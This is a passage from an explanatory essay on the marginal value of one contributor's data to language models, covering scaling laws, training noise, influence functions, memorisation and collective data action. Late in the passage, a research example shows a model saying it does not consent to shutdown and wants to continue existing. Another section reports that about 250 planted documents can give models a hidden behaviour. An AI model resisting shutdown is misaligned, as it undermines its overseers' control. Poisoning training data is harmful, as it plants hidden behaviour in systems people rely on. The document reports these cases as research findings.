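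Second, pretraining loss leaves out much of what makes a model valuable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that this loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that when pretraining loss stays the same, openly available reasoning models' scores on an index of capabilities still rise about 52% as fast as those of the best open models (uncertainty range 35% to 75%).

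Third, customers compare a model with its rivals, not with an untrained network. Suppose a company's model has a loss 0.02 nats lower than its closest competitor's, and the whole $10 billion depends on that lead. Each nat is then worth $500 billion, and one contributor's text is worth about $120, slightly more than an equal share. If half the contributors withdrew from this company alone, the 2022 constants imply that it would lose nearly all its lead. If they withdrew from every developer at once, all the models would get worse together and the lead might barely change. If customers chose mainly on price or habit, a small difference in loss might be worth nothing.

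Developers regard loss as commercially informative. When OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. But nobody outside these companies knows what a thousandth of a nat is worth to them in dollars, and that value may change whenever a rival releases a model.

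### Why some data keeps its value longer

The Chinchilla law treats all tokens alike. In *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024) asked whether each training example follows its own scaling law. They trained simple models (logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks) on particle-physics measurements, small photographs and film reviews.

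For each example, they drew many random training sets of 100 to 1,000 others, trained a model with and without the example, and averaged the difference in loss. They then fitted the formula:

average marginal value ≈ c/k^α

Here k is the number of other examples, and both c and α can differ from one example to the next. The formula explained 93% to 99% of the variation in all nine combinations of data and model. The exponents clustered between 1 and 1.5.

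This range agrees with the Chinchilla law. Differentiating the law gives an average exponent of b + 1, which is 1.28 with the 2022 constants and about 1.37 with the Epoch AI refit. Videau and colleagues estimated the slope directly from a large set of language-model runs and found an exponent of about 1.3, lower than the exponent of 2 that Kwon and Zou derived under mild statistical conditions. Covert and colleagues also proved a rate of 1/k² for linear regression, but warned that their theory leaves out error terms that may matter in practice.

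An example with a low exponent keeps its value longer. In logistic regression, these tended to be the examples closest to the decision boundary, the line at which the model switches from one answer to the other. A plainly enthusiastic film review helps a model trained on only a hundred reviews learn roughly what praise looks like. Once the model has learned this, another enthusiastic review adds little, but a lukewarm one can still help refine the boundary between praise and criticism. Covert and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, because exponents also varied widely among examples very near the boundary.

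The most valuable additions to a small training set may therefore be poor additions to a larger one. In one test, the team added 20 photographs to a set of 100. Those with the highest predicted value at that size raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for a random choice. When the set held 1,000 photographs, additions picked for a set of 100 raised accuracy by 0.05 points, about the same as random ones, while those picked for a set of 1,000 raised it by 0.17.

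The differences could become very large as the dataset grows. If two contributors' data were equally valuable in a set of 1,000 contributors, but their exponents were 1 and 1.5, the first would be worth about 300 times as much as the second in a set of 100 million. This is only an illustration, because the experiments covered small datasets and no large language models, and the predictions became less precise beyond about 2,500 examples. But even a contributor worth 300 times the average in the running example would change the loss by only about 0.00000007 nats.

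### The noise between two training runs

As with the CIFAR-10 images, chance differences between training runs make one contributor's effect hard to measure. A language model's training starts from random parameters and goes through the text in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both.

Several teams have measured the resulting differences in small models:

- *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) describes five runs of a model with 50 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. The seed alone produced a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats.
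- *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a standard deviation of 0.0082 for a model with 300 million parameters and only 200 million tokens. Varying just the starting parameters, or just the order of the text, produced nearly as much variation.
- *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared runs of a model with 124 million parameters throughout training. Those that differed only in a seed were typically at least 0.01 apart.

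The smallest of these figures is about 11 million times one contributor's effect under the 2022 constants. It is about as large as the effect of removing 10% of the text and over ten times the effect of removing 1%. A developer who trained one model with a million contributors' text and another without it could therefore easily miss the difference.

Removing one person's text would probably disturb the training run in much the same way as changing the random seed. The text that follows would fall into different batches, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites earlier evidence that a small disturbance is enough to cause most of the variation between runs. The loss could easily move by a few thousandths of a nat in either direction, so the model without the contributor might well end up with a lower loss by chance. The contributor's effect is the tiny average change in loss over many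 such runs.

In principle, a developer could detect that shift by repeating the experiment, since random differences average out over many runs. But with a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, it would take about 260 trillion runs with the text and as many without it just to make the standard error as small as the effect.

Benchmark scores have the same problem. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) ran the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times, each time on entirely different text. The average scores over ten tests were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, although scores on a single test differed by up to 1.7 points. Each version was trained on about 16 billion tokens that the others lacked, over 100,000 times what one contributor supplies in the running example.

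These measurements come from models far smaller than the ones people use. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that varying the seed is too expensive at large scales, and the variation may well be smaller there. Even if it were a thousand times smaller than in the 50-million-parameter model, it would still be more than 10,000 times one contributor's effect.

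## Measuring the influence of single documents in large models

A scaling law gives the same value to any two texts of the same length, whatever they are about, so it can't show which of a model's answers would change if a particular blog post had been missing. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the post. But at an average of 870 tokens per document, the 15 trillion tokens in the running example make up about 17 billion documents. Testing each one would take 17 billion training runs, and chance differences between the runs would hide most of the effects.

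Researchers use gradients to estimate a document's effect without retraining the model. The gradient of a document's loss is a list with one number for each parameter. Each number shows how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Developers already have efficient software for computing gradients because training uses them to adjust the parameters.

### Giving one document slightly more weight

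The best-known estimator is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. It estimates how the best parameters would shift if one document had slightly more weight in training. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) sets out the derivation. Let θ be the parameters, J(θ) the average loss over n training documents, and H the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J.

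1. Training finds the θ with the lowest average loss. At that point the slope is zero, so ∇J(θ) = 0.
2. Give document z an extra weight ε. Training now minimises J(θ) + ε × (loss on z), and the new optimum satisfies ∇J(θ) + εg = 0, where g is the gradient of the loss on z.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0. The result is H × dθ/dε + g = 0, so the parameters shift at the rate dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g.
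4. Let f be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of one answer. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate −∇f · H⁻¹g. This is the influence of z on f.

Removing the document means setting ε to −1/n, and adding a second copy means setting it to 1/n. The influence function therefore estimates a leave-one-out value, and the factor 1/n is one reason that value is so small.

Of the three factors, g shows which parameters the document affects and how strongly. H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the training set. If a small shift in some direction would greatly increase the loss on many other documents, the curvature in that direction is high, and one document can barely move the parameters that way. ∇f shows how much the output depends on each parameter. A document strongly influences an answer when it shifts parameters that the answer depends on and that the other documents barely constrain.

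Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts a noon temperature of θ degrees Celsius every day. It learns from ten readings that average 20 degrees, one of which is 29. The loss on a reading x is ½(θ − x)², so the best θ is the average, 20. The output f is the prediction in Fahrenheit, 1.8θ + 32.

- The gradient for the reading of 29 is 20 − 29 = −9.
- The second derivative of the loss is 1, so H⁻¹ is also 1.
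- The prediction rises by 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit for each degree Celsius, so ∇f is 1.8.

The influence is −1.8 × 1 × (−9) = 16.2. Multiplying by −1/10 gives a predicted fall of 1.62 degrees Fahrenheit when the reading is removed. The other nine readings average 19 degrees Celsius, so the actual fall is 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit. The estimate is 10 percent too low because the formula uses the curvature from all ten readings, including the removed one. With n readings the error would be one part in n, which is negligible for one document among billions.

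### Applying the formula to a neural network

The derivation assumes that training reaches a single best set of parameters. A neural network usually has many equally good sets, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues avoid this problem with an interpretation from earlier work, in which the analyst adjusts the finished model to do better or worse on one document, with a penalty for changing its other outputs or moving its parameters far. The formula then uses a matrix closely related to the Hessian, plus a small constant called damping, in place of H.

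The estimate describes how a finished model would respond to slightly more or less of a document, which may differ from how training would have gone without the document. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss some of a document's effects on training, such as its part in forming complex mechanisms inside the network.

The size of the Hessian is a further obstacle. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it would have nearly 3 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature):

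1. It treats the layers of the network as independent, so each layer has its own, much smaller matrix.
2. It approximates each layer's matrix as the Kronecker product of two small ones, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. One small matrix describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs do. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a full matrix of a trillion entries, but the two small matrices have only 2 million entries between them.
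3. It re-estimates the amount of curvature along each direction that the small matrices define, which corrects some of the error from the second step.

The team applied EK-FAC to four Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, covering only the type of layer that holds most of the parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as an older iterative method and orders of magnitude faster over several queries (outputs an analyst wants to trace). But the team measured accuracy by closeness to the response of a finished model, because retraining for comparison would have been too expensive.

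Searching the whole pretraining corpus would still have meant computing a gradient for every document, which would have taken about as much compute as pretraining itself, and the team would have had to repeat this for each query. They reduced the computation by compressing the gradients of dozens of queries and comparing them all with each passage in one pass. Even then, they typically scanned only about 10 million passages of 512 tokens, or some 5 billion tokens, so they probably missed some of the most influential passages.

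### Storing smaller gradients

Another way to save work is to shrink each gradient to a few thousand numbers and store it for later queries. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) does this by multiplying gradients by a random matrix, which roughly preserves how similar any two of them are. It then treats the network as a logistic regression, which already has a good formula for the effect of leaving out one example, and averages the results over several trained models. On an image task and a language task, TRAK was as accurate as a method that retrains thousands of models, and 100 to 1,000 times faster. The largest language model tested had 300 million parameters.

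Compressing gradients too much makes the ranking of training examples less accurate. In one test reported in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), TRAK correctly identified the most influential training example 68% of the time when gradients were compressed to 1,350 numbers, but only 26% when they were compressed to 450.

For larger models, the random matrix becomes too large to be practical. Reducing the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers would take a matrix of 128 terabytes. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, avoid this with a method called LoGra. A layer's gradient is built from the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs, so LoGra compresses these two parts separately and never forms the full gradient. Its matrices take about 1 gigabyte.

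Choe and colleagues used LoGra to search a billion tokens of web text for passages that influenced Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. EK-FAC would have needed 11,300 hours on an A100, a high-end processor, to handle 256 queries. At the speeds they report, LoGra needs about 59 hours to compute and store 3.5 terabytes of gradients, then less than two hours to handle the same queries.

The running example has 15,000 times as many tokens as the billion measured here. If the work grows in proportion, it would take about 890,000 processor-hours and 52,500 terabytes of storage. At the $4 an hour that Choe and colleagues quote, the processing would cost about $3.5 million. A large developer could afford that, but the estimate is for a model far smaller than the best current ones.

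The passages LoGra found were often on the same subject as the model's answer. When the answer was about a product for manipulating dreams, the top result was a scientific article on inducing lucid dreams. The matches were worse for a weaker model, Pythia-1.4B. Without an adjustment, the method also tended to return unusual documents because their gradients were very large.

### Adding up credit during a single training run

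*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduces In-Run Data Shapley, which measures a document's influence while the model is training. Each training step changes the parameters so little that a simple approximation works well. A document in the current batch lowers the loss on a test text by about the learning rate (the size of the step) times the dot product of the document's gradient and the test text's gradient. If the gradients are (2, −1) and (3, 1), the dot product is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, the document lowers the loss by about 0.05.

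Within one step, these effects add up across the documents in the batch. The order in which documents are added makes no difference, so each document's Shapley value for the step is its own effect. Its value for the whole run is the sum of its values for the steps that used it.

Wang and colleagues found a way to get the dot products from numbers that training already computes, so the simple version takes almost no extra time. A more precise version roughly doubles the training time but also accounts for interactions between documents in a batch, so near-duplicates share credit. Relative errors for a single step were under 10% for the simple version and under 4% for the precise one.

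The team tested the method on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, using the Pile, a public text collection. About 16% of the documents had negative values. When the team removed them and retrained the model, it reached a given loss in about 25% fewer steps. This is good evidence that the method can identify unhelpful text in bulk.

In-Run Data Shapley is less suitable for predicting what happens if a contributor leaves. It credits a document for lowering the loss at a particular step, even if later documents would have lowered it just as much. The credits also add up to approximately the total reduction in loss, so the average contributor in the running example would receive an equal share, which is far larger than the leave-one-out value.

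### Important for one answer, negligible on average

Influence is spread very unevenly across documents. Grosse and colleagues found that in a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, a distribution in which a few values are far larger than the rest.

Even the most influential passages did not determine an answer alone. On the team's scale, a score of 1 means adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the entire answer by about 2.7. Across the eight queries they plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model, no passage scored above 1 and few scored above 0.1, which means a rise of about 10% in the answer's probability. The answers contained much more information than any one passage supplied, so the team concluded that the model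 had learned them from many passages.

A document's influence depends heavily on the query. Wang and colleagues found that, for a text about mathematics, arXiv papers' share of the credit far exceeded their share of the Pile. General web pages helped at the start of training, but their credit soon turned negative and then settled near zero. Grosse and colleagues found that influence can also depend on word order, with a passage having a significant influence only when phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer.

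A document can influence an answer without sharing any of its wording. In one query, an AI assistant said that it did not consent to being shut down and wanted to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages included a news article about a government with no right to "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a computer asks its departing crew for an explanation, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

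Wang and colleagues found something similar when they had GPT-4 write new texts based on documents in the training set. When a new text shared only its topic with the original document, the original still ranked around 142nd out of about 320,000 on average, while a search by word overlap ranked it around 20,900th.

A benchmark average hides nearly all of a single document's influence. If a document raises the log-probability of one answer by 0.1 nats and has no effect on the other 999,999 answers in a test, the average rises by one ten-millionth of a nat. Small positive and negative effects on different answers also cancel out. A writer's work can therefore have a marginal value close to zero for the developer and still noticeably affect what the model writes about one subject.

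There is some direct evidence that a few documents can matter this much. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes an experiment with deliberately false training examples, including some that had "Canada" in place of "Italy". Removing the ten most influential examples for each subject and retraining made the model repeat the falsehoods less often. Choosing these examples with attribution methods worked better than choosing them with simpler baselines.

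### How well the estimates agree with retraining

Park and colleagues introduced a standard test for methods that predict how training data affects a model. The analyst removes a random part of the training data, retrains the model and records its loss on a test text. After repeating this many times with different random parts, the analyst calculates the rank correlation between the actual losses and the method's predictions. A correlation of 1 means the method ranked the outcomes perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

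Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, ran this test on Gemma-2B, an open Google model that they fine-tuned on instructions and answers. When they removed a random 1% of the examples, TRAK and EK-FAC predicted the results no better than guessing. The methods' predictions were also of the wrong order of magnitude, which is a reason to trust the ranking of Grosse and colleagues' scores more than their absolute size.

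Ilyas and Engstrom's own method, MAGIC, had a correlation of 0.97. It keeps the random seed and data order fixed, then works backwards through every training step to calculate the exact influence function. The high correlation suggests that influence functions are sound in principle for small changes to the data, and that the usual approximations are the source of the weakness. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, because they predict how models trained with different seeds would behave on average, while the test measured how well they predicted one particular model.

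MAGIC requires too much compute for routine use on a large model, because each query takes three to five times as much as training the model. It also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have predictable effects, and many standard procedures have to be modified first. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the compute by measuring combinations of queries and estimating the individual results. They tested this on a language model with 92 million parameters.

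Tests from late 2026 give a mixed picture of the cheaper methods:

- Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained small GPT-2-type models on controlled selections of data. The examples that three methods rated as influential were relevant on average, but did not always contain the grammatical feature or fact in question.
- *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes a check on influence scores that involved training 270 models of 67 million parameters, each with different data removed. It cautions that the scores may not predict how large the effect of retraining will be.
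- *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

Measuring influence is even harder when many documents state the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, then checked whether each method ranked the documents that stated a fact above all the others. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC 70%. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. Each of the fifty probably does have a small effect, but the methods also ranked irrelevant documents above them.

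Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the loss. When a model already gives a word a probability close to 1, the gradient for that word is close to zero, even if the word states the fact in question. Using a different loss for the gradients and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. The new loss also improved results in a separate retraining test, so current methods may have considerable room for improvement.

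These results are compatible because the tests differ in difficulty. Predicting the effect of removing a random 1% of the data requires accurate estimates for thousands of ordinary documents with tiny influences, while the test in *DATE-LM* only requires finding a few documents with large influences, which existing methods do better. A contributor might therefore learn that an essay was among the main sources of a particular answer, but there would be little evidence for a claim that the essay was worth 0.3 cents.

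### Why adding up influences can mislead

In the running example, even one contributor's data consists of about 170 web pages. The usual way to estimate the effect of a group of documents is to add up their individual influences, which assumes that each document's effect stays the same as the others are removed.

In the temperature model, the formula can underestimate the effect of removing several readings. Suppose five of the ten readings were 29 degrees and the other five were 11, so the average is still 20. The formula predicts that removing one of the high readings lowers the average by 0.9 degrees, so removing all five should lower it by 4.5. The average actually falls by 9 degrees, because only the readings of 11 remain.

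Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derive a correction for removing k identical examples from certain simple classifiers:

actual effect ≈ (sum of influences) / (1 − k × h)

Here h is the share of the relevant curvature that each copy supplies. In the temperature model, h is 1/10, and the formula gives exactly 4.5/(1 − 0.5) = 9. The sum is most misleading when k × h is close to 1, meaning almost nothing left in the training set can substitute for the group.

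The team also measured the actual effects of removing groups of examples by retraining logistic regression models on five datasets. They built 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the examples, and chose many groups whose members had something in common. The summed influences ranked the groups very well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually understated the size of the effect, often by a lot. The main exception was groups whose removal made the model better.

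One case study estimated the value of individual contributors, who were crowdworkers writing sentence pairs for a dataset of about 390,000 examples. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence. Workers whose examples improved results on some genres of text often made results worse on other genres.

Summed influences may thus give the organiser of a data strike a useful ranking of possible groups and a rough minimum for the damage, but neither is guaranteed. Koh and colleagues constructed cases in which the sum was zero but the estimated effect was large, and others in which the two had opposite signs. They also left open whether the pattern holds for neural networks. MAGIC's predictions, which are also sums of individual influences, were nearly perfect when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data but became less accurate as the share rose to 20%.

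## When a single contributor does matter

The finding that one contributor's data is worth almost nothing depends on four conditions: other people's text can replace the data, the data is a tiny share of the total, utility is averaged over many tasks, and the contributor does nothing except withhold it. Each condition fails in some real cases.

### Knowledge that few people write about

Thousands of web pages name Florence as Dante's birthplace, but the founder of a village brass band may be named on only one. If the owner withdraws that page, the training data will have no other source for the founder's name.

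*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a model's knowledge depends on the number of sources. For each question in a quiz dataset, the researchers counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. On a second dataset, people given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions were not harder in themselves.

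If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of documents, each tenfold increase adds about 10 percentage points. Removing one of ten documents then lowers accuracy on that question by about half a point, and removing one of 10,000 lowers it by about 0.0004 points. In the running example, a local historian has written the only 170 web pages about a village. On the same trend, withdrawing them could reduce the model's accuracy on questions about the village from about 37% to whatever it could achieve by guessing. This estimate is rough because the trend compares different questions, and only a third of the documents that the team checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

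To test whether relevant documents cause higher accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on the full C4 web corpus and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the full model already answered them badly. Rarity therefore makes a contributor harder to replace, but it also makes the model less likely to have learned anything from that contributor.

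A model's limited capacity is one reason to expect this. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an estimate that models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters could then store 140 billion bits, or 1,400 for each of the 100 million contributors. A date of birth within a known century takes about 15 bits, so 1,400 bits could store only about 90 such dates from a contributor who supplied a novel's worth of text.

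*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites evidence that larger models retain rarer facts. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need over a quintillion parameters to match people on questions about rare facts, but that is nearly six million times the size of the largest model they tested, so the figure is not a reliable forecast. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research, concludes that models still fail on rare knowledge even though scaling has improved their average performance.

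*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical argument that a good learner must memorise rare examples. It defines an algorithm as memorising an example's label if the algorithm predicts that label after training on the full dataset but probably would not after training without the example. Such an example has a large leave-one-out value on the very narrow test of predicting its own label.

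Suppose an app identifies birds from photographs. Its training set has only one photograph of each of 1,000 rare species, and each species makes up 0.01% of the pictures that users submit. Withdrawing one photograph lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. But if the app ignored all 1,000 species, it would get 10% of users' pictures wrong. To be accurate overall, the app has to learn from all 1,000 photographs, and each is irreplaceable for its species.

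Feldman's result concerns classification. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a later proof about examples that are the only members of their group, but notes that it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can also help a model deal with new combinations of rare features.

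A developer can make up for poor recall by letting the model look things up. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the relevant Wikipedia paragraph, accuracy rose sharply, especially on questions about rare facts. To withhold the pages, the village historian would therefore have to keep them out of the model's search results as well as its training set.

### Single books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models for memorization of 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book.

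Long exact matches almost never happen by chance. Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would have only a 0.5% chance of getting 50 in a row.

Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 Meta model, could reproduce passages covering 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, each with a probability of at least 50%. The figure was 0.12% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books. At a 1% probability threshold, the figures were 91% and 0.38%. Cooper and colleagues also got the model to produce a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book from its first few words. But most of the 200 books they tested had less than 2% coverage, even at a 0.1% threshold.

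*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses a more sensitive test, with a separate threshold for each book, and finds more memorisation. It reports that 69% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53% of *The Hunger Games* and 31% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* were memorised. Some of the memorised passages are so unlikely to be generated that no realistic number of attempts would produce them.

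Even when a model can recall much of a book, the author may not be able to change the model by withdrawing it. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* suggests that Meta may have trained on the book several times, or that fan forums, reviews and school reports supplied long quotations, though neither explanation fits all the facts. If the model learned much of the text from quotations elsewhere, removing the official text would leave them in place. Kadrey could probably remove a larger share of the training text that came from *Sandman Slim*, but the model had memorised almost none of his exact words.

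*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, came closer to measuring one book's marginal value. Jia and Nagaraj gave models short passages from 12,916 books, each passage missing a character's name, and asked them to fill in the name. In one passage, from *The Lightning Thief*, somebody pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the answer is "Grover".

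Jia and Nagaraj found that a book's presence in Books3 significantly improved models' accuracy on that book. Because models might also do better on these books if they are better known, the study separated the two effects by using the fact that Books3 contains a larger share of the books from some publication years than from others. The improvement was larger for less popular books, which fits the idea that reviews and summaries can partly replace a famous novel but not an obscure one.

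The law professor Matthew Sag summarises the size of the effects in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*. Accuracy rose by 21% to 23% for GPT models and by 7% to 9% for Claude, Gemini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but there was no detectable effect for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. These are relative changes, so a rise from 10% to 12.2% correct would count as 22%.

Sag objects to calling this a gain in "performance". Supplying a missing name depends heavily on having seen the book, and he argues that it is almost no evidence that a model is better at translating, summarising or drafting. He also points out that earlier researchers used the same test to detect memorisation.

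He is right that the study does not show a general improvement of a fifth, and anyone who cites it for the commercial value of books should take his objection seriously. But a narrow test is appropriate for asking whether a single book matters to anything at all. The near-zero result does not hold on such a test, because utility is no longer averaged over everything the model can do. How much the developer loses when an author withdraws a book then depends on how often users ask about that book, which Jia and Nagaraj did not measure.

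### Small datasets and scarce experts

One contributor's share is larger in post-training, though someone who contributed 150,000 of Olmo 3 7B's 45 billion post-training tokens would still account for only one in 300,000. But individual post-training datasets can be far smaller, particularly when people write them by hand.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The demonstrations used to teach the model how to respond covered about 13,000 prompts. If the contractors had shared the work equally, each would have supplied about 325 demonstrations, or 2.5% of the set. This dataset was influential despite its small size, but it isn't typical today, because newer models use much more post-training data, a lot of it synthetic.

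Evaluation sets are often smaller still. GPQA, which Rein, Hou and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 448 science questions written by experts, and developers often report results on a subset of 198. Each question in the subset is worth about half a percentage point of the score. Withdrawing questions would make it harder for the developer to tell how good a model is, though it would not make the model worse.

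The damage depends on which questions are withdrawn. If a chemist withdrew 20 typical questions out of 198, the random error in the average score would grow by only about 5%. If the 20 were instead the only questions about a particular branch of chemistry, the developer could not measure the model's ability in that branch.

*A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, a 2026 post on the newsletter Data Leverage, argues that such bottlenecks are becoming more common. As companies apply general models to more fields, they need data and judgements from people who know each field well, and a contributor may be one of only ten experts on a task. The post predicts that developers will try to depend less on these people by using licensed data, partnerships and synthetic data, but that this will shift leverage towards whatever remains scarce.

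The argument is plausible, but no measurements support it. An expert who contributes a large share of a small dataset may still be replaceable. If a developer can hire another chemist for a few thousand dollars, the first chemist's refusal costs the developer that amount and delays the work somewhat. An expert has much more power when the knowledge is hard to find elsewhere and the other experts refuse too.

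### Planted documents

People who add or alter data, rather than withhold it, can affect a model even when their share of the training set is tiny.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 planted documents were enough to give models of every size a specific unwanted behaviour, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest models, the planted text was 0.00016% of the training tokens. Success depended on the number of planted documents, and their share of the data made little difference.

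Removing 250 ordinary documents from the same training sets would have had no measurable effect. The finding is consistent with the scaling laws because they predict average loss, which can stay almost the same while a model acquires an odd behaviour that appears in rare circumstances.

The experiments stopped at 260 billion tokens, far short of the 15 trillion in the running example. In a related test, further training on ordinary text gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues present the result as a security problem that needs better defences. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* sets data poisoning aside as ethically and legally complicated, and recommends only lawful and open forms of pressure.

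### Algorithmic collective action

Some coordinated changes to data are much more benign. For example, freelancers might all format their CVs in the same unusual way so that a platform's software learns to associate the format with an in-demand skill. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) analyses how large such a group has to be for this to work.

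In their model, a firm trains a classifier, a program that assigns labels to data. A fraction α of the population joins the collective. Its members add a signal to their data, such as the unusual format, and change the label to one they have agreed on. The collective's success, S, is the probability that the classifier gives the agreed label to a randomly chosen person's data once it contains the signal. For a classifier that is optimal for its training data, the guarantee is:

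S ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × ξ × Δ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. Δ is the largest amount by which ordinary data with the signal favours another label over the agreed one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a platform has a million CVs, and 1,000 freelancers join the collective, so α is 0.1%. Ten of the other CVs happen to contain the same signal, so ξ is about 0.00001. In the worst case, all ten have a different label and Δ is 1. The formula then gives 1 − 999 × 0.00001, a success rate of at least 99%. If the collective had only ten members, their CVs would equal in number the ordinary CVs containing the signal, and the guaranteed success rate would fall to zero.

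The classifier chooses the most common label among similar examples. Of the 1,010 CVs with the signal, 1,000 have the collective's label. The other 999,000 or so CVs don't contain the signal, so they are irrelevant. The collective therefore only needs to outnumber the few people whose data already looks like its own.

If the same 1,000 freelancers deleted their CVs instead, the remaining 999,000 would have almost the same mix of skills and formats, so the best classifier for them would be almost identical to the old one. Coordinated alteration has a larger effect because it supplies nearly all the examples of something new. Withdrawal can have a comparable effect only when the people who leave hold nearly all the examples of some kind, as the village historian does.

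Overall accuracy may hardly change in either case, so the collective's data could still have almost no marginal value to the firm. But the members succeed by their own measure, which is how the classifier treats CVs with their signal.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 freelancers' CVs, using a small language model that labelled each CV with up to ten technical skills. When members of the collective changed both text and labels, they consistently controlled the model's output with well below 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training CVs. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the CVs that already had the desired label, which was 1% to 5% of the dataset, depending on the skill. Even then, they could not reliably make that label the model's first choice.

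The collective did better against models with more training, as the theory predicts. A less accurate classifier weakens the guarantee, and Hardt and colleagues corrected the formula for this effect in a 2024 revision. Neither the theory nor the experiment covers large chatbots, whose contributors have no labels to change and whose developers filter the text before training. The results also give little support for acting alone, since Hardt and colleagues describe individuals in large populations as largely powerless to change a model systematically.

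### Privacy protection and poor coordination

A firm can use differential privacy to set a mathematically guaranteed limit on how much each person's data affects its model. In the usual method, the firm caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise during training. In the simplest version of the guarantee, changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

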